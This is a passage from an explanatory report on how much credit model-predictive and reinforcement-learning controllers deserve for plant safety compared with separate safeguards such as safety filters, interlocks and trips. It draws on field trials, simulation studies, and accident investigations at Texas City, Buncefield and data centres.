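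When the profit and the limits are all linear, as they are here, at least one best point is at a corner of the allowed region. One product in the survey used linear programming for this step, so its solution was always at a corner. Products with a quadratic objective could reach solutions inside the region.

The dynamic layer must move the plant to the corner without breaking a limit on the way. From a feed of 90 and steam of 18, raising the feed to 100 first would push the impurity to 550. Raising the steam to 20 first lowers the impurity to 450 and takes the pressure drop only to 190, so the plan starts with the steam. If the steam can change by at most half a tonne per hour each minute, this step takes at least four minutes.

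At the corner, the column has no margin on either limit. Suppose dirt builds up in the column and adds 10 millibars to the pressure drop. The reading rises to 210, and the column stays over the limit until the program moves back to a feed of 95 and steam of 19, where the profit is $4,180. At the operator's old settings, the same dirt would have raised the pressure drop only to 180. Engineers therefore have to set the optimizer's limit below the point at which the column becomes dangerous. They might set an automatic shutdown at 230 to leave room for small breaches.

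A faulty sensor is worse, because the optimizer uses up whatever margin the readings show and can turn a small fault into a breach. Suppose the pressure sensor starts to read 10 millibars too low. At the corner it reads 190, which looks like spare capacity, so the optimizer raises the feed to 105 and the steam to 21. The sensor then reads exactly 200, the limit, but the true pressure drop is 210, and the recorded profit has risen to $4,620. At the old manual settings, this fault would have done no harm.

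### Operators and time in service

Operators can switch a predictive controller off, but they can also take a single valve away from it or narrow the limits. If they take away a valve, the program treats it as an outside disturbance. In the example, capping the feed at 85 moves the best point to a feed of 85 and steam of 17. This costs $660 an hour compared with the original corner, but leaves a margin of 30 millibars below the pressure limit.

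If the operator also fixed the steam at 17, the program would have nothing left to adjust, although the plant's records would still show it as switched on. Time in service can therefore overstate how much an optimizer does. Neither Qin and Badgwell nor Samad reports hours in service, so we can't tell from their surveys how many of the installed controllers were running at a given time, or how much they were free to adjust.

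Some controllers also switch themselves off. The main products from Aspen Technology and Honeywell, two large vendors, did so immediately if the plant lost a measurement that engineers had marked as critical. Aspen's product also shut off if it couldn't find a way to stop a quantity such as a tank level from rising or falling indefinitely, or if its planned moves ended too far from the target. If a less important sensor failed, both products kept running for a while, using the model's prediction instead of the reading.

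When the predictive controller stops, the PID loops below it can keep holding their setpoints. This works well partly because most refinery units settle at a new steady state if nobody touches the valves. Some widely used controllers had models that could represent only such processes. The elongated plasmas in the tokamak experiments, by contrast, would have been lost within milliseconds without active control. A refinery can usually run for an hour without its optimizer, so switching it off is a useful safeguard.

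Over time, the plant also changes in ways the model doesn't capture. Catalysts lose activity, and a technician may retune a PID loop whose old behaviour is built into the model. To build a new model, engineers may have to test the plant around the clock for 5 to 15 days, changing each input 8 to 15 times. The products in the 1999 survey had no good way to detect when a model had become too inaccurate. A controller with an outdated model can make poor moves, which gives operators a reason to tighten its limits or stop using it.

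According to Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, experienced operators at many plants also have to halt automatic control because of the weather, for example when rain suddenly changes the air temperature. Yokogawa was promoting its own alternative, so it had an interest in stressing the problem.

If operators take over when conditions are difficult, the hours under predictive control will mostly be the easier ones, which makes the optimizer's record look better than it otherwise might. Even years of safe operation with the optimizer could be due in large part to operators who knew when to switch it off.

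### Why plants assign safety to other equipment

Engineers would find it hard to prove that a commercial predictive controller is safe. None of the products that Qin and Badgwell surveyed made full use of the planning methods that guarantee stability when the model is perfect. Engineers relied on simulation instead, but they couldn't simulate every case, because even 20 limits, each of which may or may not be restricting the plant at a given moment, produce about a million combinations. They didn't see stability as a serious problem and were more concerned with practical questions, such as when a model was good enough to stop testing. The mathematical guarantees described earlier therefore cannot explain the good record of these controllers up to 1999.

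Plants rely on a separate safety instrumented system, not the optimizer, to prevent an explosion. This system consists of the sensors, logic and valves that trip the plant. Under IEC 61511, the international standard for this kind of protection in the process industries, engineers have to keep it separate enough from the ordinary control system that a fault there cannot stop it from working. The standard lets them count ordinary control as a protective layer, but generally for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk, which matches the failure rate of one in ten in AIChE's screening table. Engineers have no basis for crediting an optimizer that acts through the ordinary control system with a larger reduction.

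Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis to estimate whether a plant has enough safeguards. They start with how often something goes wrong and multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails. Suppose a control failure would over-pressurize a vessel once in ten years. A separate trip fails to stop the rise one time in a hundred, and a relief valve fails one time in a hundred. If the two fail independently, the vessel ruptures at a rate of

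0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year

or once in 100,000 years.

The optimizer can affect only the first number, how often the trip has to act. The 0.1 used here is already close to the lowest rate that HSE accepts for an ordinary control system, so a company cannot claim a much lower accident rate in this calculation by installing a better optimizer. The trip and the relief valve together reduce the rate ten-thousandfold, regardless of which program runs the plant.

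Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each part matters:

| Change | Calculation | Ruptures per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| The controller causes ten times as many emergencies | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| One fault disables both safeguards in 1 of 1,000 emergencies | 0.1 × about 0.0011 | 0.00011 |
| Someone has bypassed the trip | 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 | 0.001 |

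A controller that is ten times worse raises the risk about as much as a rare fault shared by the trip and the relief valve. Losing the trip is ten times worse than either. The controller still matters, though, because a plant that needs its last two safeguards once a year can tolerate far fewer mistakes in maintaining them.

The calculation also assumes that emergencies stay equally frequent when the plant runs closer to its limits. With a controller that reduces variation, the plant should trip less often, but if the company then raises production until the margin is gone, trips may become as frequent as before. Engineers would have to measure the frequency again after installing MPC to know which effect was larger.

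### Reinforcement learning in chemical plants

Chemical plants were already using learned models for control in the 1990s. The 1999 survey counted 93 applications of nonlinear MPC, 49 of which used vendor products with neural networks. To guard against conditions outside the network's training data, Aspen's product estimated the reliability of each prediction. When confidence fell, it gradually turned off the network's contribution and relied on a simpler linear model. The optimizer still searched for control moves as other predictive controllers did.

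RL came into use much later. The best-known case is a distillation column in Japan, where Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learned policy control the valves for 35 days in January and February 2022. The column separated two substances with similar boiling points. The policy had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible. Existing automatic controls had not managed this, so operators had been setting the valves by hand.

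Yokogawa trained the policy in a simulator based on the plant's design. The companies then checked its choices against past records, including periods when the plant had problems, and against live data. They also asked whether experienced operators were satisfied with its instructions. They let it control the column only after these checks, with the plant's interlocks still in place and a plan for dealing with a malfunction. The control system also worked with separate emergency-shutdown and fire-protection equipment.

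The companies say that the policy needed "basically, no human intervention" and that all its product was good enough to ship. They do not say whether an interlock ever acted or how ready operators were to intervene. The test shows that the policy could do a job that had needed a person, but 35 days is far too short to show much about rare accidents. A controller that caused a dangerous situation once a year, on average, would have a 91% chance of getting through 35 days without one and a 37% chance of getting through a whole year.

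ENEOS Materials, which had taken over JSR's synthetic-rubber business, formally adopted the controller after almost a year of testing, which included a period after a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control, coped with outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C, and needed no new model after the plant was modified during the shutdown. The 40% refers to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so the plant's total energy use presumably fell by a smaller percentage. The companies also say that the controller improved safety by removing the risk of mistakes in manual inputs. This is plausible, but they give no count of errors or incidents before and after.

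Yokogawa (2025) has since installed several RL controllers at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They run a unit that uses a chemical called an amine to remove acid gases from natural gas. Yokogawa again started in a simulator, then introduced the controllers in three phases. It reports 10% to 15% lower amine and steam use, about 5% lower electricity use and far fewer manual interventions. These were initial results, and a detailed evaluation was still under way.

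Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* states that the plant's existing safety and interlock functions remained fully intact. The article also claims that the controllers find good strategies without a predefined model. But they were trained on a detailed simulator, so errors in the simulator could still have affected what they learned.

Some other recent projects leave the final decision to people. The chemical company Evonik and the software firm Imubit started a pilot in Singapore in April 2026. The software will advise operators and engineers, and Evonik will decide on any further use after reviewing the results (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). Evonik also regularly uses models at plants in Germany and Belgium. These models were trained on more than a million simulations and recommend settings within seconds. Chemical Processing's *Evonik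 Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reports that daily steam use in one process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model. The operators review each recommendation before they change anything, as Google's operators did in 2016. Evonik is working on sending the results to the control system automatically.

### What accident counts would and would not reveal

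Neither the surveys nor the vendors' announcements compare accident rates with and without MPC. Even a complete list of accidents might not reveal a difference. Suppose 10,000 plants each have one hazard like the vessel above, with a rupture rate of 0.00001 per year. Together, they would average one rupture every ten years. If MPC halved the number of emergencies, the expected total over 20 years would fall from two ruptures to one, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

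Counting trips would reveal the difference much sooner. The same 10,000 plants would have about 1,000 emergencies a year without MPC and 500 with it, so one year of records would be enough.

A company that can afford MPC may also have newer instruments and more engineers, so comparing its plants with other companies' could attribute the benefits of both to the software. Comparing the same unit before and after installation, at a known level of production, would be better. The count of emergencies would also have to include the hours when operators had switched the controller off, since some emergencies in those hours may have started while it was on.

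## Experiments that vary the controller or the constraints separately

An operator could learn whether the optimizer or its safeguards kept a plant safe by changing one and leaving the other alone. Hardly anyone does this on a working plant, and Luo and colleagues did not have time to do it in their building trials. Google's engineers came close when they ran random settings and then several versions of an optimizer on one live server floor. Other researchers have run learned controllers with and without a safety filter, mostly in simulators and occasionally on real robots.

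### Random settings on a live server floor

In the random test by Lazic and colleagues, the program changed every fan speed and valve opening every 30 seconds:

new setting = old setting + v

Here v is a random number between −Δ and +Δ. If the result fell outside the allowed range, the program used the nearest limit. Suppose a fan may run at 40% to 80% of full speed and Δ is 5 percentage points. If the fan is at 78% and v is +4, the result is 82%, so the program sets the fan to 80%. Three hours of this produced 360 random settings for each fan and valve.

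Lazic and colleagues do not publish the real ranges or the value of Δ. They suggest that an operator without past records could start with a narrow range and gradually widen it. They call the exploration safe and plot the temperatures from one run, but do not give the peak temperature or the number of breaches. A reviewer asked whether the team had also monitored temperatures at critical points. The team mentions only the limits on settings in the published paper, so it is unclear whether anyone was ready to step in.

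Random settings are also a fairly gentle test. The floor had dozens of cooling units, and each moved independently. With 49 units, the average fan speed would vary only one-seventh as much as that of a single fan, because most of the random changes cancel out. A faulty optimizer could slow every fan at once. The test therefore shows that the limits, together with the floor's own tolerance, are enough to handle three hours of random control. To show that they are enough to handle a consistently wrong controller, the team would have had to hold all the fans and valves at the low end of their ranges.

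The team then let MPC run the floor for about a day with each of three models. The optimizer had limits on its settings and steps throughout, so this part of the experiment mainly varied model quality.

| Data used to build the model | Readings close to target | Cost of fans and water |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random settings | 86% | 110 |
| One week of PID control | 77% | 118 |
| Three hours of MPC without exploration | 88% | 140 |

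The costs are in arbitrary units and cover only the readings close to target. The most expensive model cost 27% more than the cheapest but held the targets slightly better. A poor model wasted money on this floor, but Lazic and colleagues report no overheating with any of the models. However, three days of mostly steady operation would be unlikely to reveal a rare failure.

The week of PID records held 56 times as much data as the random test but produced a worse model. The PID controllers had kept the air a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water, so the model could learn that relationship without learning what the valves did. Luo and colleagues later had the same problem with Trane's records.

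Over one day, MPC scored 18% lower on the measure it was minimizing than PID did over a week under similar conditions. PID did better on that measure when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded, and it kept temperatures closer to the target. The team estimated that MPC saved 6% in money, or about 9% when it controlled the temperature at the servers directly. The comparison shows that MPC was more efficient overall, but it gives no evidence that MPC made the floor safer than PID did.

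### Penalties compared with corrections

Rui Tan's group at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore kept the learning method fixed and changed the safeguard. In *Toward Physics-Guided Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Data Center Cooling Control*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues trained a policy on a simulated data hall whose hot zone had to stay at or below 32°C. Every 15 minutes, the policy set the temperature and flow of the supply air. Its reward favoured low power use and a temperature near a target such as 21°C.

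In one version, a penalty in the reward was the only safeguard. The policy had to encounter high temperatures before it could learn to avoid them. It sometimes exceeded the 32°C limit by more than 15°C, and lowering the target didn't solve the problem.

The other versions added a separate safeguard. One switched to maximum cooling after a breach, and the rest used safety filters, which corrected an action if they predicted a breach. These filters build on two proposals from 2018. The "shield" of Alshiekh and colleagues blocks actions that would break a formal safety rule, and the "safety layer" of Dalal and colleagues adjusts continuous settings using a linear model. The Singapore team tested a linear safety layer and two filters of its own based on the physics of the hall.

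The counts below cover 50 days of learning and are calculated from the team's published ratios, with breaches under the penalty alone set to 100. The team tested a chilled-water system and a simpler one in which refrigerant cools the air directly.

| Safeguard | Breaches, chilled water | Breaches, direct cooling | A quarter of breaches exceeded the limit by more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | 100 | 100 | 14.5 / 9.1°C |
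| Maximum cooling after a breach | 71 | 64 | 7.6 / 8.0°C |
| Linear filter | 100 | 112 | 2.3 / 2.7°C |
| Physics filter, assumes the hall settles within 15 minutes | 91 | 138 | 1.5 / 2.4°C |
| Physics filter, follows changes within the 15 minutes | 1 | 5.5 | 0.8 / 1.0°C |

With chilled water, the best filter allowed five breaches in 50 days, while the penalty alone allowed about 500, or roughly one in ten control periods. The policy and its learning method were the same, so the filter explains most of the difference. But the two middle filters hardly reduced the number of breaches, and with direct cooling they increased it, although the breaches were much smaller. A filter with a poor model can therefore result in more breaches than no filter.

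The fallback did poorly because it waited until the hall was already too hot. Sha's Simplex design would have switched earlier.

*Green Data Center Cooling Control via Physics-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2022) extends the study and reports a test, first published in the earlier paper, that used server-load records from a real data centre. There were 3,446 breaches with the penalty alone, 42 with the best physics filter from the first test, and 18 with a more cautious filter that assumed the steepest rise in load seen in past records. Average power was 79.5, 81.3 and 82.2 kW respectively, compared with 110.7 kW for the conventional controller. Compared with the penalty alone, the cautious filter cut breaches by more than 99% and used 3% more power, which was still 26% less than the conventional controller used.

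In a more detailed simulation with uneven temperatures, a policy with no safety term used about 15% less power than PID but often broke the limit. The filtered policies used about 14% less. Across these tests, most of the savings remained when the filter handled safety. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* apparently refers to this work in the comparison mentioned earlier.

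The team reports how many breaches occurred, but not how many commands the filters corrected. If the best filter changed half the commands, the policy itself was still unsafe, whereas a rate of one in a thousand would mean the policy had mostly learned to keep within the limit.

### How often a filter intervenes

A simple calculation shows why the number of corrections matters. If the filter misses all kinds of unsafe command equally often,

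breach rate = rate of unsafe proposals × chance that the filter misses one

Suppose a random controller proposes an unsafe action in one step out of 10, the optimizer does so in one out of 1,000, and the filter misses one unsafe action in 100. The random controller with the filter then causes a breach once in 1,000 steps, the same rate as the optimizer without the filter. The optimizer with the filter causes one in 100,000. The optimizer and the filter each reduce the breach rate a hundredfold, so they contribute equally to the reduction.

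Whether an optimizer makes a plant safer depends on the controller it replaces. If the optimizer and the plant's old rules each propose an unsafe action once in 1,000 steps, switching to the optimizer doesn't improve safety. An optimizer may also be better than a random controller at finding actions that look safe but aren't. If its model has the same error as the safety filter's model, it can settle on the unsafe actions that the filter misses.

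A low intervention rate can also be the fault of the filter. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) reports the following results for one learned policy:

| Filter | Steps on which it acted | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 41% |
| LatentSafe | 7.2% | 30% |
| SafeOnly | 13.5% | 28% |
| UNISafe | 37.7% | 20% |

The filter that intervened least often let through the most failures. With a second policy, LatentSafe intervened on 9.3% of steps, and failures rose from 44% to 51%. UNISafe cut failures to 15% but left 28% of runs unfinished, compared with 4% without a filter. Judged only by intervention rate, the first policy would have looked far better with LatentSafe than with UNISafe.

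A filter can do even more harm if it no longer fits the controller. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports that when a robot moved soft objects without a filter, 57.8% of runs were safe. A fixed filter trained in advance reduced this to 18.2%, while one that kept adapting to the controller raised it to 80.2%.

At the other extreme, the fallback can control the system most of the time. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained policies to choose both a control action and the time until the next one. With that time fixed on a pendulum problem, the safety layer overrode the policy on 80.6% of steps. The result was essentially the simple backup controller, so even a perfect record would have been almost no evidence about the policy.

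*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) ran the same learned policies on real robots with a filter on and off. With the filter on, the robots broke none of the limits in the tests. The study also compared its filter, which kept the robot on the path that the policy had planned, with one based on a control barrier function. The robot completed the task 37% more often with the study's own filter. The barrier-function filter often pushed the robot into situations that the policy had not met in training, from which it struggled to recover. Some interventions may therefore result from earlier ones, so a raw count of interventions may overstate the policy's errors.

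Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, observed a related problem on a small drone. A policy trained without the safety filter followed its path badly once the filter was added. Such a policy can keep issuing commands that would break a limit, and the filter's repeated corrections make the motion jerky. A policy trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

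### Learning behind a filter

A policy trained with a safety filter isn't necessarily safe without it. In the server hall from the theory section, at 26°C with freely adjustable cooling, the filter raises any proposal below 2 units to 2. Proposals of 0, 1 and 2 therefore earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the safe one. Without the filter, a proposal of 0 would take the hall to 28°C.

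*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that a policy trained behind a safety filter, without information about the filter, can eventually perform as well as one trained to account for the safety limits, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. A plant could therefore have an excellent record of efficiency and safety even if its policy often proposes unsafe actions.

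Designers can discourage unsafe proposals by penalizing corrections. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues got their best results with a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. In the hall, raising a proposal from 1 to 2 would add a penalty of one unit, and raising it from 0 to 2 would add four. Their method penalizes unsafe proposals before any limit is broken, but they note that it can't guarantee the finished policy will always make safe ones.

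Some evidence suggests that policies learn to need fewer corrections. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robot policies trained with a filter learned to avoid unnecessary overrides. When *FAITH* (2026) removed this kind of training from its method, rewards were lower and safety was slightly worse, possibly because the policy then proposed more unsafe actions.

However, fewer corrections do not make it safe to remove the filter. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trained agents with and without a shield, then tested each one for 1,000 games in both conditions. All the agents did about equally well with the shield on, but the agent trained without a shield did best with it off. Even with a penalty of 100 for every blocked action, the shielded agents did not learn to avoid danger as well as the unshielded one, probably because they had seen too little of what happens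 after a dangerous action.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*. They trained 880 agents in simulation, with ten random starting points for each set-up, and evaluated them with and without the safety layer. They conclude that training with such a layer always carries a risk that the agent will come to depend on it. Not every agent did, so an operator would have to test each policy separately.

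Removing a safety shield gradually may keep an agent from relying on it too heavily. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) found this overreliance in agents whose shield was suddenly switched off, and proposed applying the shield less and less often during training so that the agent begins to experience the consequences of its own mistakes. That is reasonable in a simulator, but in a chemical plant the safety filter is there to prevent those consequences.

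Training without a filter doesn't guarantee safety either. In a simulated grid with pools of lava, *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that an unshielded agent earned a reasonable reward but broke the safety rule throughout training. Breaking the rule reduced its reward too little to change its behaviour.

### What each result would mean

These experiments suggest how to divide the credit in a plant, if its owner were willing to run the tests.

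| Result | Who gets most of the credit | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Random settings cause no breach | The limits on settings | The plant tolerates mistakes, or random changes cancel out |
| The optimizer causes no breach without a filter | The optimizer | The test left out difficult conditions |
| A filter that reliably catches unsafe actions seldom has to act | The optimizer | The optimizer has found actions that the filter misses |
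| The filter often acts and the plant stays within its limits | The filter | The filter is too cautious, or causes some of the trouble itself |
| The filter seldom acts and breaches continue | Neither | – |

To interpret the third result, engineers have to test the filter separately, for example by giving it commands already known to be unsafe. The size of each correction also matters, because trimming a fan speed by 1% all day may be less important than preventing a single shutdown of the fans.

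Of the field trials and machine experiments covered so far, only the random test on Google's server floor clearly produced one of these results, and it favours the limits, at least for a short period. The simulated cooling studies favour the filter during learning. Neither result applies directly to a refinery or a tokamak, which may tolerate much less.

### What simulators leave out

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) cites a review by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of studies of RL in building control tested it in a real building. Su and colleagues describe real-world tests in power systems as rare, and warn that a method that satisfies limits in theory may violate them in practice because the simulator differs from the plant.

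Testing in a simulator can also make a filter look better than it is. In the main tests by Wang and colleagues, the simulated air had the same temperature throughout the hall, exactly as the filter's model assumed. For the test with uneven temperatures, the team used the same kind of airflow simulation to build the filter's model and to simulate the hall. A real hall would have differed from the filter's model in both cases. The simulated servers also kept running at temperatures that would have shut down real ones.

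Published comparisons can be biased as well. When Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate earlier studies of safe RL from their original code, they found that in some, the safe method had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning. After they corrected for this, almost all of the claimed improvement disappeared. Repeated runs from different random starting points help, but they don't test how a controller handles a stuck valve, a miscalibrated sensor or an alarm that an operator has switched off unless someone has programmed those faults in.

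An operator could get some of the missing evidence without giving the optimizer control. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling in data centres, proposes a "shadow mode" in which the optimizer reads live sensors but its commands are only logged. Engineers could pass those commands through the filter and count how many the filter would change. However, the old controller would still be running the plant and restoring its safety margin, so an optimizer that would slowly use up that margin could look harmless.

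## Accident reports: how protection fails

Researchers can test the loss of a safeguard in a simulator, but the fullest accounts of safeguards failing in working plants come from official accident investigations. Investigators documented two 2005 accidents in unusual detail, one at a refinery in Texas and the other at a fuel depot in England. In both, people rather than an optimizer were managing the flow of liquid, and several layers of protection had stopped working before they were needed.

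### Texas City, March 2005

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes an explosion at a BP refinery that killed 15 people and injured 180. Operators were restarting a 52-metre distillation tower after maintenance. Its level gauge covered only a 1.5-metre span near the bottom. One alarm used the gauge's signal and sounded at a reading of 72%. A separate switch should have sounded a second alarm at about 78%.

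Some of this protection was already missing. Operators had reported that the gauge was inaccurate, and the sight glass, which should have let them see the level directly, had been too dirty to read for years. Technicians had begun testing the alarms the day before, but a supervisor stopped them because there was no time, then signed the form saying the tests were complete.

The night shift began to fill the tower at 2:15 a.m. The first alarm sounded at 3:09. The second never sounded, and nobody noticed. The operator stopped filling when the gauge read 99%, but the liquid was already above the gauge's range, at a depth of about 4 metres. The first alarm stayed on until the explosion, so it could give no further warning.

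The day shift resumed filling at 9:51. Under the written procedure, operators were supposed to set the outlet valve to automatic to hold the level at 50%. After a confused exchange about where to send the product, the operator closed the valve by hand. For about three hours, liquid flowed in and almost none flowed out, although a faulty flow reading falsely indicated some outflow. Meanwhile, the gauge showed the level slowly falling.

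| Time | Gauge reading | Level implied by the reading (m) | Actual level (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 2.6 | 20 |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 2.6 | 30 |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 2.4 | 43 |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 2.4 | 48 |

The gauge worked by buoyancy. Once liquid covered it completely, a further rise did not change the reading. The reading fell, probably because the liquid became less dense as it warmed. The operator expected the level to drop during heating, so the false reading looked normal.

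At 12:42 the operator started to open the outlet valve, and liquid began to leave the tower at 12:59. At first this made matters worse, because the hot outgoing liquid passed through a heat exchanger and warmed the incoming feed, which made the liquid in the tower expand and begin to boil. At 1:14 it overflowed into the pipe at the top, even though the total amount in the tower was already decreasing.

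The weight of liquid in that pipe opened three relief valves. They sent about 196,000 litres in six minutes to a drum and vent stack that could together hold 86,000. The drum's high-level alarm did not sound in time, and the stack was open to the air. Some of the liquid drained into a sewer, but enough shot out of the stack to form a flammable cloud, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited.

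No interlock shut off the feed when the level was too high. An earlier safety review had concluded that overfilling the tower was not a credible scenario, partly because the tower had a level gauge and an alarm. But the refinery left those instruments off its list of critical equipment, and they got little maintenance.

None of the Board's key technical findings concerns an optimizer. Even a basic control loop might have prevented the accident, because the faulty level reading never fell below 78% that morning and a loop set to hold 50% would have kept the outlet open. Operators avoided that setting because a low level could cut the flow to the furnace and trip it, which would have stopped the start-up. The furnace's effective interlock therefore encouraged them to overfill the tower, which had no interlock.

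### Buncefield, December 2005

*Buncefield*, a report by the two agencies that jointly regulated major industrial hazards in England as the COMAH Competent Authority, explains how petrol overflowed from a storage tank near Hemel Hempstead. The resulting explosion injured more than 40 people, and the fire burned for five days. A separate investigation board had reported earlier but could not publish everything about the underlying causes until criminal proceedings ended.

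A delivery into the tank began on the evening of 10 December. At 3:05 the next morning the level gauge stuck. All three of its alarms depended on the same reading, so none could sound. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006) gives the flow at that time as 550 cubic metres an hour. Between then and 5:37, when petrol was spilling from the roof vents, about 1.4 million litres, nearly a quarter of the tank's capacity, entered with no change on the control-room screen.

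An independent switch should then have closed the pipeline valves and sounded a final alarm. The switch had a lever for testing, and a padlock had to hold the lever in its working position after a test. The manufacturer had not made this clear, and the contractor who installed the switch thought the padlock was only meant to deter tampering. Nobody fitted the padlock, so the switch could not work.

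The remaining safeguards depended on people who lacked the information to act. The screen could show only one tank fully at a time, and this tank's display was behind several others. A red emergency stop button on the screen had never been connected to anything. Another site controlled the pipeline, and the supervisors did not know that the flow had risen from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. When people finally saw the vapour cloud, someone pressed the fire alarm. The alarm started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud.

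The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, or about once a week. Supervisors often freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and they did not always log the fault. The COMAH Competent Authority points out that the switch was also frequently inoperable, and that each device's failures made the site more dependent on the other. For much of the time, neither of the tank's two layers of protection was reliable.

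Supervisors decided how to fill the tanks, and the Authority lists no optimizer among the causes. According to Process Engineering's *Buncefield report targets level gauging systems* (2007), the investigation board had already concluded that this type of gauge could fail in several ways. Nine of the proposals in the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) are about high-integrity systems to keep fuel in the tanks.

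### What an optimizer would have made of the readings

In both accidents a simple calculation would have exposed the false level reading. At Texas City, about 20,000 barrels a day were entering the tower and the faulty meter showed about 4,100 leaving, a difference of roughly 105 cubic metres an hour. Each metre of the tower held about 11 cubic metres, so the level should have been rising by more than 9 metres an hour. At Buncefield, a later version of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the site did not have it.

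An optimizer could use its model to make this comparison, but it might not. Commercial predictive controllers usually correct their forecasts to fit the sensor, so one at Texas City might have kept lowering its forecast to match the false level. For the model to help, engineers would have to program the controller to treat a persistent gap between forecast and sensor reading as a fault and stop the feed.

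### Cooling failures in London and Illinois

Data-centre operators publish much less about their failures. Google Cloud's *Multiple Cloud products experiencing elevated error rates, latencies or service unavailability* (2022) reports that several redundant cooling systems in London failed at the same time on 19 July 2022, during extreme heat. Engineers received an alert at 2:33 p.m. London time. By about 4 p.m. Google was shutting down some low-priority computing to reduce the heat. At 6:05 p.m. the engineers switched off the servers in the affected building, and the cooling system was working again at 10:13 p.m.

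Redundant machines protect well against separate breakdowns, but a heatwave affects all of them together. The last safeguard was switching off the servers, which removed the source of heat and prevented damage but caused an outage. Google also made the outage worse by accidentally routing internal traffic away from all three zones in the region instead of only the affected one. Some customers could not reach stored data until engineers corrected the mistake.

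Google had been using its AI cooling controller since at least 2018, but the incident report does not identify what was controlling the cooling in London. ITPro's *Google shut down data centre due to multiple cooling failures* notes that the report also does not explain why the cooling failed. So it is not known whether a learned controller was running or, if one was, whether it helped or did harm.

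In November 2025, a cooling failure at a CyrusOne data centre in Aurora, Illinois, halted markets run by CME Group, a large futures exchange, for more than ten hours. Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025) reports the company's explanation that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining the cooling towers before freezing weather, and the cooling system became overloaded. The company's statement doesn't mention a learned controller, but it is too brief to rule one out.

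The headline of de Wet (2025), *'N+2' data centre cooling outage causes chaos in futures market*, describes the site's cooling as "N+2", meaning it had two more units than it needed. Data Center Frontier's *2025 Data Center Failures* nevertheless classes the outage as a single-point failure. Both descriptions can be right, because one mistake in a procedure can affect every unit that depends on that procedure. After the outage, CyrusOne installed more backup cooling, according to a company statement cited by Dey for Reuters.

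A more recent failure in the Netherlands is better documented. In July 2026 a three-millisecond voltage drop knocked a chiller controller offline at a site that hosted Google equipment (Google Cloud, 2026). The controller did not signal the water pumps to restart. The chillers still had power but shut down because no water was flowing. Construction work had made the backup unavailable. The server hall reached 44°C about two hours after the fault. Staff restored the flow by switching the pumps from automatic to manual control.

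Google's report does not mention a learned controller at that plant. If an optimizer had been choosing temperatures there, its commands would have been useless while the lower-level controller was offline. An optimizer's fallback often runs on the same local control system, so both can fail together.

### Why optimizer accidents may not appear in the records

None of these accounts lists an optimizer as a cause. But a few well-documented cases cannot rule out that a predictive or learned controller has contributed to an accident elsewhere. To check, someone would have to search process-safety databases, regulators' reports and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI systems. Even a thorough search that found nothing would be weak evidence that optimizers are safe.

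Many near misses are never investigated. Texas City had eight earlier serious releases of flammable material from the same stack, and most start-ups had produced high liquid levels in the tower. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, neither BP nor the previous owner investigated them. At Buncefield, the manager did not know how often the gauge had stuck. If companies miss repeated faults in a level gauge, they may also miss an optimizer that occasionally pushes a plant too close to a limit.

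Reports also tend to leave out what the controller was doing. Google's London report has detailed figures for the effect on each cloud service, but nothing about how the cooling system chose its settings. Futurism's *In Irony-Soaked Incident, Amazon Data Center Shuts Down Due to High Temperatures* covered the overheating of an Amazon data centre in Virginia in 2026 but gave no cause. The AI Incident Database relies largely on published reports, so it would probably miss a controller that no report had mentioned.

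Optimizers are also often off when an accident happens. Amoco, which then owned the Texas City refinery, found in a 1996 analysis that incidents were ten times more likely during start-ups than during normal running. Operators are likely to have a predictive controller switched off during start-ups. An optimizer could still have contributed earlier, by leaving the plant with little margin when the operators took over. An investigator who began the timeline at the first alarm would miss this.

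Finally, a company may count the wrong events. BP took the low injury rate at Texas City as a sign that the refinery was safe, but the rate mostly reflected everyday accidents and was a poor measure of the risk of an explosion. An optimizer's injury-free operating record has the same weakness.

### Safety as a property of the whole plant

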